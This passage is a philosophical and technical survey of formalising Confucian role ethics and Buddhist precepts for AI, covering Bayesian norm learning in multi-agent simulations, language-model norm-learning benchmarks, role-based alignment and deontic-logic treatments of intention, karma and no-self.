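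Defenders can point out that Confucian roles include a duty to object. Zhu, Williams and colleagues stress that a good friend remonstrates with a friend who is about to do wrong, and they want robots to rebuke people before a wrong act, when it can still do some good. They concede that a son's rebuke of his father may be ineffective or discouraged because of the difference in power. The duty is therefore clearest between friends, since neither is the other's superior. A designer who wants a subordinate robot to object to its supervisor would have to write that norm explicitly and probably give it priority over the norm of obedience.

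Bell's appeal to standards outside roles, such as human rights, is the more reliable safeguard, because a robot's owner can choose its roles and could easily remove a safeguard that depends on them. Bell's standards could be written as prohibitions that apply in every relationship, like the norm against helping anyone to cheat. A follower of Ames might see this as giving up on role ethics.

### Rites instead of rights

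All the norms in these demonstrations bind the robot. The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim has considered the other side of the relationship, what people might owe to robots. In *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023), he and Alan Strudler argue for treating robots as bearers of rites instead of rights. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Kim works, the proposal responds to worries about the risks of giving robots rights.

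A passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Confucian Proposal of Robots as Rites-Bearers Not Rights-Bearers* contrasts Western and Confucian respect. In the Western kind, I respect you by not infringing your right to make reasonable choices, and sometimes by helping you carry them out. In the Confucian kind, I show through my actions that I value you for your role in a ritual interaction, where ritual (li) includes everyday courtesies. Confucian respect could therefore apply to a robot that makes no choices worth protecting. For example, a nurse might owe a robot teammate a civil answer because of how they work together, and one could write this as an ordinary norm with the nurse as the actor.

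The proposal depends on whether a robot can take part in a rite or is only an object people use in one. Mourners handle a coffin with care, but the coffin isn't a participant in the funeral. Kim and Strudler's reason for respect is that it sustains a quality of relationship that humanity needs to flourish. This gives people a reason to avoid habits of rudeness, whether or not the robot is a participant. It gives less support to the claim that the robot itself bears rites, especially given Confucius's doubt that a man without ren has any business with ritual.

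Rites also assign roles, some of them low in status. They only prescribe how to treat someone within a role and, unlike rights, give that person no claim against a degrading one. This may not matter for a machine with no interests. If robots turned out to have interests, rites alone would leave them in the position that Higgins fears for people who do not fit their roles.

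## Agents that infer obligations from a shared practice

An agent could work out a community's norms by watching its members, instead of following norms that designers have written for the agent's roles. Tan Zhi-Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, gave a Confucian reason to study this approach in a 2020 talk. It was part of a wider case for pluralism in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values.

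Game theorists usually treat norms as a way of coordinating people who already have preferences. Zhi-Xuan said that on some readings of Confucianism, norms are also valuable in themselves, because they are standards for judging things and ways of expressing attitudes. The philosopher Kwong-loi Shun, for example, holds that ritual forms may be mere conventions, but that without them people could not express reverence or make it intelligible to each other. If so, norms precede individual values and shape them. Anyone modelling human values would then need to model how people learn norms through observation, instruction, ritual practice and punishment.

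### Adding norms to a Markov game

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, model the first of these processes, observation. Their model starts from a Markov game, in which several agents act simultaneously at each step. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent i has a reward function Rᵢ, which represents its own desires by giving a number to each change of state.

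A norm-augmented Markov game adds norms. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions, h, and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. Each agent has a degree of belief Pᵢ(ν) that everybody complies with ν nearly all the time, and a cost Cᵢ(ν) for violating it. Written for single norms, the new reward is

R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − Σ Pᵢ(ν) Cᵢ(ν) ν(h), summing over all candidate norms ν.

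The agent counts a violation as bad in itself, even though nobody punishes it. This is the closest the model comes to the Confucian idea that norms have their own worth. The model omits the other half of that idea, that norms also shape desires. Its norms only restrain the agents' desires, because Rᵢ never changes.

The norms are of two kinds. A prohibition pairs an action with a result, such as moving to a square that holds an apple on somebody else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline:

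⟨Dirt(river) > 0.3 ∧ Look(m) = cleaner, Cleaned(m, river), 20⟩

This means that if the river is more than 30% polluted and agent m looks like a cleaner, m must clean it within 20 steps. The rule works like the conditional obligation O(p/q) with a time limit. Agents normally collect rewards while respecting the prohibitions, but when an obligation is triggered, they switch to fulfilling it. They handle several obligations in the order they arose, so a trivial duty can delay an urgent one.

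### From conduct to belief

The learner assumes that all the other agents follow the same norms and know for certain what they are. This is often false, since the others may be learning too. But the assumption lets the learner pool its observations of everybody without having to work out what each agent believes about the norms.

What gives a norm away is conduct that self-interest doesn't explain. Suppose that a hungry agent walks past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land. The learner starts with a probability of 0.1 that a norm forbids taking such apples. It expects an agent to walk past with probability 0.95 if the norm exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) After three agents have walked past, Bayes' rule gives

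(0.1 × 0.95³) / (0.1 × 0.95³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.78.

| Observation | Probability that the norm exists |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| One agent walks past | 0.26 |
| A second walks past | 0.53 |
| A third walks past | 0.78 |
| A fourth takes the apple | 0.20 |

A single violation undoes most of the learning, because it is 14 times as likely without the norm as with it. The 0.3 is just as important, because if the agents weren't hungry, they would walk past whether or not the norm existed, and the learner would find out nothing.

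In the simulations, these likelihoods come from the learner's model of how others plan. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's expected long-run reward, including any penalty for violating the norm under test. The learner updates its belief in each candidate norm separately. In the first two of the four experiments, it obeys a norm only once its belief reaches 0.95, so at 0.78 it would still take the apple. An apple is worth 1, each action subtracts 0.01 and violating a prohibition subtracts 1, so a forbidden apple is worth −0.01 once the learner accepts the norm.

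### What the simulations found

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents live on a grid with apple orchards and a river. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Agents look like cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians", and each has its own territory. Each of the 68 candidate norms has a starting probability of 0.05. Each condition has 13 runs.

In the first experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who practised five norms. It picked up most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions. The Bayesian learner had an advantage in this comparison because it started with a working model of its world and a list of rules that included the right ones. Its average belief that farmers had a duty to pay cleaners reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, and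 the learner took their failure as evidence that there was no such duty.

The learner also accepted too many norms. By the end it had found 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms it accepted, about four of 13, were in force. Some of the extra norms were harmless, since an agent that must clean the river at 30% dirt will usually also clean it at 40%. Others were mistakes. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so agents never moved about when it was that dirty, and the learner concluded that moving was then forbidden.

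The five norms made the group better off. Total reward kept rising and few orchards dried out, mostly thanks to the duty to clean.

A third experiment replaced agents as they died with "children" who knew none of the norms. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when lives lasted only 50 steps, but obligations tied to a role died out even when lives lasted 600. Every agent can demonstrate a general prohibition, while a young cleaner has only one older cleaner to learn from. The agents also drew a new set of norms to follow every ten steps, so they often dropped a duty halfway through. Of these norms, a Confucian would most want to hand down the role duties, but the model leaves out the teaching and correction that Confucians rely on to do so.

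In the last experiment, three agents started with no established norms, tried some out and learned from each other. They converged on shared norms, many of them pointless. In 6 of the 13 runs they came to believe that nobody should move while facing east. (The paper prints this share as 0.46%, which must be a proportion, since one run is already 8%.)

### Language models as newcomers

Later researchers gave similar tasks to language models, with less success. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a simulated café, shop or other public place for 200 steps. The community had a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as queueing in a zigzag, and a red cross marked anyone who broke it. The model then had to run errands without breaking the norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3% of episodes, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the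 norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so its main difficulty was finding the norm. People reached 88%, though that figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from other agents' compliance. Compliance is the main evidence in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed others ignore this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but revised its belief only after it was penalised itself. With the invented numbers above, three such observations would have cut a belief of 0.78 to about 0.001. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms from zero to at most 13.7% but hardly improved its learning from others' conduct.

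In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer join a debate in which the other agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed a norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". Models did better with added components for inferring norms, but they also copied habits that nobody enforced, even when copying carried a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol mostly avoided copying such habits in a smaller test by Li and colleagues, on eight norms that it had already mastered. The sanctions may explain the difference, since the red cross in Li and colleagues' test marks the offending move, while a refusal to talk leaves the newcomer to work out what it did wrong. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists distinguishing individual norms from societal ones as an open problem and mentions Bayesian updating as a possible approach.

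### The standards of a role

Learning a norm doesn't settle whether an AI system should follow norms or do what its user wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A person's preferences change over time, differ between contexts and depend partly on social norms, some of them oppressive. A system that aims to satisfy preferences therefore has to choose which ones, and the preferences themselves don't determine that choice.

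Common training methods already use role standards. When companies train a model on human feedback, they typically ask people whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful. These people are judging how good the response is as an assistant's answer, which may differ from what they would like for themselves.

A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants. It helps someone torn between two hard-to-compare careers understand the options, without pretending to know which is better. It gives the user's values more weight than a passing request, and it may refuse to harm other people.

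This resembles Confucian role ethics, but the standards for a Confucian son get their authority from a long practice, and AI assistants have no comparable practice. A learner therefore has no experienced agents to watch, and somebody has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards, and ideally to reach terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Agreement may be hard to reach, but they reply that people who disagree can often use separate systems, and that agreeing on norms is at least easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

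Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument to companies, markets and governments. They want "thick" models of value, which represent shared norms and roles explicitly and record the reasons behind them. A preference ordering can show that somebody ranks honesty above convenience, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues describe this work as still mostly theoretical.

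### Convention and li

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan cite one work on Confucianism, an article by Kurtis Hagen about Confucius's sense of ritual. They cite it when discussing what their model leaves out, where they write that practices and rituals may be best represented as habits or skills, whereas the model emphasises abstract rules. None of the mathematics comes from a Confucian text. Confucianism therefore serves as motivation for the model, and this connection is made mainly in the 2020 talk.

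A Confucian could object that the model captures convention but not li, because li requires the right attitude. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people call it filial to feed one's parents, when they feed their dogs and horses too, and asks what the difference is without reverence. The model can't represent this difference because its norms classify histories of states and actions. A reverent son and a resentful one who do the same things get the same verdict.

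Some scholars would put less weight on attitudes. Fraser (2012), in *The Limitations of Ritual Propriety*, credits early Confucianism with correcting a modern tendency to value ritual mainly for the attitudes it expresses. Li also orders society and forms people's characters. Seligman, Weller and colleagues (2008), in *Ritual and Its Consequences: An Essay on the Limits of Sincerity*, draw on the Confucian Xunzi for the idea that ritual creates a shared, conventional world. On these readings, it matters less that a robot lacks reverence.

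The model doesn't represent how practice forms character. Practice changes what an agent believes about the norms but not its desires or violation costs. An agent that had respected its neighbour's orchard all its life would start picking fruit there as soon as its belief in the norm fell far enough. Sarkissian (2010), in *Confucius and the Effortless Life of Virtue*, discusses the passage in which Confucius says that, after decades of learning, he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the mark. To represent this, Rᵢ would have to change with practice. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents might learn the motivation to comply by trial and error, which would be a first step.

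The gap is widest in the case of the ruler's stairs, where Confucius kept following the old bowing rule after others had dropped it. The model defines a norm as a rule that agents follow nearly all the time, so the old rule no longer counted as one. A learner at court would have dropped it and treated Confucius as an occasional violator of the new rule. It would have accepted the silk cap and the new bow for the same reason, that most people had adopted them. *In Defense of Ritual Propriety* (Stalnaker 2016) defends ritual propriety as a virtue that always depends on prevailing social norms, which brings li closer to the model. Even so, Confucius had a reason for treating the two changes differently, and a learner couldn't find that reason in a record of who complies.

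### Learning bad norms

The same method would learn a bad norm as readily as a good one. The 68 candidates include a duty for cleaners to clean the river and a duty for cleaners to pay somebody. In a population that practised both, cleaners would clean the river and hand over apples, and a newcomer who looked like a cleaner would come to believe in both duties by the usual update. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that some norms are harmful and that intrinsic violation costs help keep them in place. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms which emerge among AI agents may become entrenched or exclude agents that don't conform.

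Confucians could reply by citing the duty to remonstrate. The *Analects* tells children to remonstrate gently with their parents, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* says that a son who simply obeys when his father is wrong is not filial.

This is a good answer to the charge that Confucian ethics is blind obedience, but it helps the model less. One could add remonstration as an obligation, triggered when somebody is about to do wrong. But if "wrong" means violating a norm the agent has inferred, the agent will scold cleaners who don't pay, and so reinforce the bad norm. To avoid this, the agent needs a standard that it didn't get from watching people comply. Confucians have one in yi, or rightness, but no part of the model corresponds to it.

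Remonstration also wouldn't affect what others learn. On the usual reading of the *Analects* passage, children whose parents won't listen should remain respectful and not disobey. Observers learn only from what an agent does, so an agent that objects to a norm and then complies gives them the same evidence as one that approves of it. Their belief in the norm would keep rising no matter how many agents objected.

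A better model would distinguish whether people practise a norm from whether they have good reason to. It would treat compliance mainly as evidence about the practice, and objections as evidence about the reasons. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan want future agents to reason about what norms are for and to adapt them, which would require something like this model. The good assistant described in *Beyond Preferences* already does something like remonstrating, since it may try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone. To do so, it would need an idea of harm that came from somewhere other than that user's conduct.

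## Buddhist precepts, intention and the denial of a self

The norms in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model classify what agents do, which was already a problem for li. It is a bigger problem for Buddhist ethics, where an act's moral quality lies in the intention behind it. Buddhists also deny that a lasting person does the act and answers for it later. Both doctrines complicate even the simplest Buddhist rule, the precept against killing.

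### The first precept as a formula

In Pali the precept reads *Panatipata veramani sikkhapadam samadiyami*, "I undertake the training rule to abstain from taking life." Access to Insight's *Going for Refuge & Taking the Precepts* explains that *pana* means anything that breathes and is conscious. The rule therefore protects people and animals, including insects, but not plants.

Standard deontic logic would turn this into O¬k, with k for "killing takes place". That formula mentions no agent. STIT logic offers two better candidates. Let d mean that a certain deer dies:

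- O¬[i]d: agent i must not bring about the deer's death
- O[i]¬d: agent i must make sure that the deer does not die

The first formula is closer to the precept. According to Access to Insight, people who keep the precept make all other beings safe from them, but no one can make any being safe from everything else. The second formula would therefore violate the principle that "ought" implies "can".

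### Undertaking a rule

The operator O suggests a demand that comes from outside the agent. Access to Insight contrasts the precepts with "Thou shalt" and describes them as principles of training that people take upon themselves. Lay followers receive them from monks at almost every service, and the more earnest ones undertake them again every day. The same text calls the precepts "binding" on the laity, so they carry something like an obligation, but each person creates it by undertaking them at a particular time.

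With r for the rule and t for the time, this becomes

Undertakes(i, r, t) → Bound(i, r, t′),

for every t′ after t until the undertaking lapses. "Bound" should obey weaker laws than O. In standard deontic logic every theorem is obligatory, but nobody undertakes theorems. Standard deontic logic also excludes conflicting obligations, whereas people often take on commitments that turn out to clash. The consequence rule holds only in part. Somebody bound not to kill is bound not to kill gently, but has hardly undertaken to "abstain from killing or learn the flute". A sensible rule would pass from a kind of act to its sub-kinds and stop there.

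Undertaking the precept against killing does not explain why killing is wrong. In an example from Access to Insight, a person who never formally takes the precepts but keeps them out of an innate sense of right and wrong still earns merit and a good rebirth. Presumably, then, killing also brings demerit to people who never took the precept. So the logic needs one notion for being bound by a rule and another for acts that are unwholesome whoever does them. It also needs a way to represent dispositions, because śīla, the usual Buddhist word for moral discipline, involves one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have śīla when they have committed themselves to a set of rules and are disposed to follow them. No deontic operator expresses a disposition, which is a fact about how somebody would behave.

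Many Buddhist statements that sound like rules can equally be read, without any obligation, as descriptions of how a spiritually developed being behaves. Finnigan (2011), in *Buddhist metaethics*, reports that Damien Keown reads the precepts partly as condensed descriptions of the Buddha's conduct, which guide whoever seeks nirvāṇa, the end of suffering. The matching formula is O(¬k/n), where n means that the person seeks nirvāṇa. It has the same form as Prabhākara's Śyena command, which binds only people with a certain desire. A murderer with no interest in nirvāṇa would break no rule, so here too something else has to make killing wrong.

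All five precepts are abstentions. Access to Insight explains that people cannot love on command, so a rule to be loving at all times would be impossible to keep. Love and compassion are instead ideals that a person trains towards. Abstentions also make the precepts easier to formalise because they can hardly conflict, since a person who sits still and says nothing keeps all five. But that person would still be keeping them while a child drowned nearby, so the precepts on their own have the same gap as Liu's rules for robots.

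### What counts as killing

The Pali commentaries define taking life as a volition. It is the volition to kill, expressed through body or speech, which leads to an act that ends the life of a living being. The being must be present and the killer must perceive it as living. Most of this fits into one line:

Kill(i, x) = Living(x) ∧ Perceives(i, Living(x)) ∧ Int(i, Dead(x)) ∧ Causes(act of i, Dead(x))

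The act may consist of words, so a person who orders a killing also kills. The line still needs a clause requiring that the volition cause the act. Without it, a man who plans to poison his uncle, and accidentally runs him over on the way to buy the poison, satisfies every condition.

This definition gives better results than plain STIT logic. If a hunter shoots a deer at long range and it dies, the commentaries' definition counts this as killing, but STIT logic implies that he did not see to the deer's death, because his choice did not rule out a miss.

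| Case | Intends a death | A creature dies | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gardener stamps on a scorpion to kill it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He treads on a scorpion he has not noticed | No | Yes | No |
| He stamps on a toy that he takes for a scorpion | Yes | No | No |
| He digs, knowing that worms will die | No | Yes | No, if foreseeing is not intending |

In the first two cases, the same boot has the same effect on the same creature, but only the first act is killing. In the toy case, nothing has died, so the gardener has not taken life. Yet the Buddha says, in a passage in Access to Insight's *Intentional action*, "Intention, I tell you, is kamma" (the Pali form of karma). The gardener therefore still acquires bad karma, and a logic needs separate verdicts on whether an act is killing and whether it brings bad karma.

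An intention operator must not let us infer "he intends to kill worms" from "he intends to dig" and "digging necessarily kills worms". Olson's Kantian logic allows inferences of this kind. Machine ethicists already have tools for distinguishing intended harms from side effects. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes how Pereira and several co-authors used logic programs to represent the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm as a side effect but not as a means.

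Buddhist practice seems to give more weight to side effects than that doctrine does. Vividness' *Traditional Buddhism has no ethical system*, an essay hostile to traditional Buddhist morality, notes that the monastic code forbids monks to dig and that Buddhist farmers have worried a great deal about the death of worms. An operator that completely ignored foreseen deaths would not capture this concern.

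The word cetanā is also broader than "intention". Keown takes it to be the faculty of moral choice, and thinks that choosing requires recognising alternatives. As *Karma, Moral Responsibility, and Buddhist Ethics* (Finnigan, 2022) reports, his evidence includes the story that the Buddha hesitated after his enlightenment and agreed to teach only at the third request. Keown's reading suits STIT logic, which is built on choices among alternatives. Finnigan is sympathetic to a wider reading, in which cetanā includes a person's whole orientation towards what they experience. For example, a jealous man may see a friend's promotion as an insult before he chooses to do anything about it. Int(i, p) requires a definite p, which his jealousy may not have.

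### Greed, hatred and delusion

For Buddhists, an intention is unwholesome when greed, hatred or delusion drives it. In Buddhist usage, recognising a state as hatred already involves seeing it as something to give up. Hatred in this sense is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once, as "cruel" does. A logician could let h stand for "i feels hatred" and add the rule F(h/⊤), which forbids h unconditionally, but this would treat hatred as a neutral fact and leave the condemnation to a separate rule.

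Replacing the rule with □(h → unwholesome) makes the connection necessary and gives the right inferences, but it is still hard to decide when h is true. Suppose a judge is angry with a torturer. A neutral description of her pulse and the sentence she wants to impose won't determine whether her anger is hatred, because that depends on whether the anger distorts her view of him. Someone has to evaluate her state of mind before h can be assigned a truth value.

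Delusion is harder still, because deluded people don't know they are deluded. A man who kills his dying father may sincerely say he did it out of compassion. A strict Theravāda teacher may answer that believing a killing could be compassionate is itself a delusion. Some Mahāyāna texts allow that killing can be right when it prevents greater suffering. Both sides could accept Int(i, father's pain ends) and still disagree about the act.

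### A computer model of the mind

Two groups of rules for computers come from the Abhidhamma, the most systematic part of Theravāda scripture. It describes the mind as a flow of thoughts, each made up of several mental factors. Of the 52 factors, 13 can occur in good or bad thoughts, 14 are unwholesome and 25 are wholesome. Volition is one of the seven factors that occur in every thought.

*On Computing the Behavior of the Mind from an Eastern Philosophical Perspective* (Karunananda, Goldin and colleagues, 2015) puts this scheme into OntoBM, an ontology, which is a structured store of concepts that a program can reason over. The 52 factors could in principle form about 4.5 quadrillion sets, but the Abhidhamma recognises only 89 kinds of thought, so most of the scheme's content is in the rules about which factors go together. A user selects some factors, and the program adds those that must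 accompany them or shows why no such thought exists. For example, it rejects the combination of greed and hatred because the two never occur in the same thought.

An earlier program shows the rules in more detail. Ranatunga (1996), in *On Computing Mental States*, used the programming language Prolog to describe 45 types of consciousness that ordinary people have. Applied to a thought rooted in hatred, the rules give 17 factors:

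- the seven universal ones, including volition
- five common ones, such as effort and decision
- delusion, shamelessness, fearlessness and restlessness, which occur in every immoral thought
- hatred itself

Further states, such as jealousy, avarice or worry, may join these, one at a time.

Since every thought contains volition, volition alone cannot make a thought good or bad. In Ranatunga's classification, only 20 of the 45 types of thought produce karma, eight of them moral and 12 immoral. The other 25 also contain volition, but they result from earlier karma or only perform a function in perception. So the Buddha's statement that intention is karma needs qualifying, and an operator for cetanā would have to record which other factors accompany the volition.

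Neither program yields any obligations. Karunananda and colleagues call greed with hatred an "illegal" combination, but they mean that such a thought cannot occur, not that people shouldn't have it. Ranatunga's rules treat abstinence from wrong action as a mental state that can accompany a moral thought, so the program could report that somebody abstains but not that they ought to. A designer could add a prohibition for each of the 12 immoral types, but this would command people's thoughts directly, which the precepts avoid. The programs also do not represent animals, neighbours or property, so they could not state the precept against killing.

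Karunananda and colleagues say that tests of OntoBM against the Abhidhamma text are encouraging, but give no figures. These tests measure how faithfully OntoBM follows the text, so they are no evidence that minds work this way. OntoBM also relies on a medieval summary, and *Mind in Theravada Buddhism* says that scholars have sometimes turned to that summary too quickly. It finds the commentator Buddhaghosa more attentive to the Abhidhamma as a method of analysing experience. A fixed table of combinations is likely to obscure that method.

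### Answering on Friday for Wednesday's theft

Suppose that Mina undertakes on Monday not to take what isn't given. On Wednesday she steals a mango from her neighbour's tree, and on Friday he asks her to pay. With m for Mina, the case is

Undertakes(m, r, Monday) ∧ Breaks(m, r, Wednesday) → Answerable(m, r, Friday).

In Mīmāṃsā, a duty belongs to the agent whom the prescription identifies. Ciabattoni and colleagues noticed that this principle seems to require quantification over individuals, which basic Mīmāṃsā deontic logic (bMDL) lacks.

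The Buddhist objection concerns m, which occurs three times and seems to name one thing that lasts from Monday to Friday. According to the doctrine of no-self, there is only a series of physical and mental events, each depending on others. Finnigan explains that the Buddha's opponents accused him of moral nihilism because, if there are no selves, there seem to be no agents, and so no actions for karma to reward or punish.

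The *Milindapañha*, a dialogue between King Milinda and the monk Nāgasena, contains an early reply. The king imagines a thief who argues that the mango he stole is not the mango the owner planted. Nāgasena answers that the thief is still responsible, because the stolen mango depends causally on the planted one. By analogy, a thief cannot escape responsibility today by claiming to be a different person from the one who stole the mango yesterday.

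Nāgasena's answer is easy to write down. Replace Mina with three person-stages, s₁ on Monday, s₂ on Wednesday and s₃ on Friday, and let C(x, y) mean that y grows out of x through the right kind of causes:

- Undertakes(s₁, r) ∧ C(s₁, s₂) → Bound(s₂, r)
- Bound(s₂, r) ∧ Breaks(s₂, r) ∧ C(s₂, s₃) → Answerable(s₃, r)

The new version has no symbol for a lasting Mina, but the Friday stage still has to pay. It also allows for rebirth, in which karma is supposed to pass to a life with a different name and body, because C can hold between lives even if no other relation does.

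The difficulty is mostly in the words "the right kind of causes". If Mina's talk about mangoes on Monday tempted her brother into the orchard, her Monday stage is among the causes of his Wednesday stage, but he shouldn't inherit her vow. Nāgasena's own example has the same problem. The neighbour's tree may have grown from a mango from somebody else's orchard, but that doesn't make its fruit that person's property. We could require the causes to run within a single stream of events, but then we have to explain what makes it a single stream. If the explanation appeals to an owner, it reintroduces the self.

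Unlike identity, causal continuity also permits branching. This hardly matters for people, but software is routinely copied. If somebody duplicates a delivery program on Thursday, two Friday stages are causally continuous with the Wednesday stage that damaged a parcel, and under the second formula both are answerable. The customer might then claim compensation twice, so a designer would have to add a rule for dividing the debt.

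Most Abhidharma philosophers held that only momentary events ultimately exist. Stealing a mango takes longer than a moment, since the thief has to walk to the tree, pick the fruit and leave. So s₂ must be a bundle of events, and these philosophers regarded bundles as conventional groupings, just like persons.

### Agents by convention

Many Buddhists respond to the problem by distinguishing conventional truth from ultimate truth. It is conventionally true that Mina stole a mango, but on at least one version of the distinction, talk of Mina does not describe how things ultimately are.

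On this view the original formula needs no rewriting. The symbol m can stand for the series of stages, as long as it stands for the same series each time. The incompatibility objection fails at its first premise, because a symbol can keep its reference without presupposing an unchanging substance. The commentaries treat the first precept in the same way. According to Access to Insight, "living being" is a conventional expression, and strictly speaking, the killer destroys a life faculty. Buddhists evidently thought they could state a rule in ordinary words and do the metaphysics separately.

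Buddhist schools disagree about whether anything ultimately real underlies the convention. Most Abhidharma thinkers hold that momentary events do, so a version of the formula with very short stages would be closer to the ultimate truth than one about Mina. Madhyamaka philosophers deny that anything does. Mark Siderits interprets them as holding that our customary standards of acceptance are all we have. If so, s₁ is no more real than Mina, and rewriting the formula has no metaphysical advantage.

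The schools also disagreed about where a karmic debt exists between the theft and the payment. If only momentary events exist, it is hard to see what carries the debt from Wednesday to Friday. In the formulas above, C links the two days directly. Philosophers of the Yogācāra school proposed an underlying store-consciousness that keeps debts like seeds until the conditions are right for them to sprout. Some Madhyamaka critics replied that this brought back the lasting self. A programmer would probably agree with Yogācāra that storage is needed, since a program has to keep the record somewhere. But the Madhyamaka criticism is not decisive, because each stage could pass a copy of the record to the next without anything lasting unchanged.

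### Responsibility without a self

The two truths let us call Mina answerable, but they don't explain what that involves. Finnigan finds that historical Buddhists argued about how karma works, though they never doubted that it does. Many modern philosophers drop rebirth and treat karma as the way actions shape character. Mina's theft would then make her a little greedier. Finnigan objects that this loses the idea of desert. The traditional rewards of karma include health and a long life, but good people fall ill like anyone else. Charles Goodman argued in 2002 that Buddhists should also give up the idea of moral responsibility, a position Finnigan considers extreme and inconsistent with the tradition.

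On Daniel Breyer's forward-looking account, Buddhists may hold people responsible because doing so motivates them to act in ways that end suffering. Breyer adds that practitioners should regard themselves as fully responsible for their choices, but not regard others as responsible for theirs. On this view, Mina should blame herself on Friday, but her neighbour should not blame her.

The predicate Answerable(s₃, r) cannot express this, because its truth does not depend on who is judging. Breyer's account needs a place for the judge, as in HoldsResponsible(x, y), which would be correct when x and y belong to the same person and incorrect otherwise. Goodman later suggested modifying this so that we hold only ourselves responsible for wrong actions and only others for good ones, which requires a third place for the action. Adding places is simple, but the formula then expresses advice on how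 people should regard one another rather than a fact about Mina. Finnigan thinks this general approach is promising, though Breyer's version cannot include the backward-looking idea that Mina deserves to pay.

### Machines without cetanā

Karunathilaka (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Buddhist Thought*, argues from the Abhidhamma that computation is purely physical and involves no consciousness or mental factors, so AI systems have no cetanā (intention), produce no karma and cannot be moral agents. Karunathilaka places responsibility for any harm they cause on the people who designed, authorised or deployed them.

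The argument doesn't rule out representing Buddhist ethics formally, and Karunathilaka doesn't claim that it does. OntoBM has an entry for volition, though it has no volition itself. Karunathilaka proposes the five precepts as principles for designing and governing AI. The first would support human oversight of autonomous weapons, and the fourth, against false speech, would support labels on AI-generated content. The argument also doesn't exclude artificial moral agents in the sense used in machine ethics, since these need not be conscious.

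Whether a machine has cetanā, or volition, affects which formula it should get. Without cetanā, a machine can neither undertake a training rule nor kill in the commentaries' sense. Its designers have to impose a prohibition from outside and state it in terms of outcomes, as in O¬[i]d, which makes the precept the command it was not supposed to be. The commentaries' definition of killing still applies to the people involved, because a volition to kill can act through speech, and so presumably through an order to a weapon.

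Some Buddhists would dispute the premise that machines have no minds. Duckworth (2020), in *A Buddhist Contribution to Artificial Intelligence?*, emphasises that Buddhism explains the mind without an owner or agent. He thinks that Yogācāra's rejection of a sharp division between subject and object strengthens the case for machine minds, and calls it a quick step from there to consciousness in a robot or even a thermometer. That step is too quick for ethics, since a conscious thermometer might still be incapable of greed or generosity. But Buddhists can't reject moral machines for lacking a self, because they hold that people lack one too. Karunathilaka's argument avoids this problem because it depends on missing mental factors rather than a missing self.

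### Is there an ethical theory to formalise?

A more basic doubt is whether Buddhism contains anything systematic enough to express in a logic. Vividness defines morals as statements about right and wrong without explanations, and ethics as including justifications. It finds only morals in traditional Buddhism. The precepts and other lists give no reasons, so they don't help when considerations conflict. Vividness argues that even the term "training rule" suggests the precepts were not originally about morality. It compares them to the regulations of an overseas military base, which forbid soldiers to steal from villagers because the unit needs the villagers' goodwill.

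There is good evidence for part of this. Keown writes that Buddhism never developed a branch of learning for the philosophical analysis of moral norms. Finnigan cites Georges Dreyfus's similar observation that Tibetan authors discussed the precepts in practical terms but wrote rich, systematic treatises on knowledge and language. They evidently could build theories but did not do so for ethics.

The claim that the texts contain almost no justification is less convincing. In a discourse that Access to Insight quotes, a disciple reasons that he loves his life and does not want to die, that what is unpleasant to him must be unpleasant to others, and that he therefore cannot inflict it on them. The Buddha derives the first four precepts this way. The last step is a question ("how could I inflict that upon another?"), so a logician would have to supply the moral premise, but the passage is still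 an argument.

Another discourse, the Buddha's advice to Rāhula, contains a general test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, you should not do an action if you know that it would lead to affliction for yourself, for others or for both. If you know that it would not, you may do it. With A(x) for "x leads to affliction", this is nearly a deontic logic already:

- A(x) → F(x)
- ¬A(x) → P(x)

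These permissions are much broader than Mīmāṃsā ones because they cover every harmless act. However, the test does not compare afflictions, so taken literally it forbids a surgeon from causing any pain. This limit supports Vividness. Śāntideva's rule about small and great pains does compare afflictions. In *Śāntideva*, Goodman (2016) credits him with a level of generality that is hard to find elsewhere in Indian thought.

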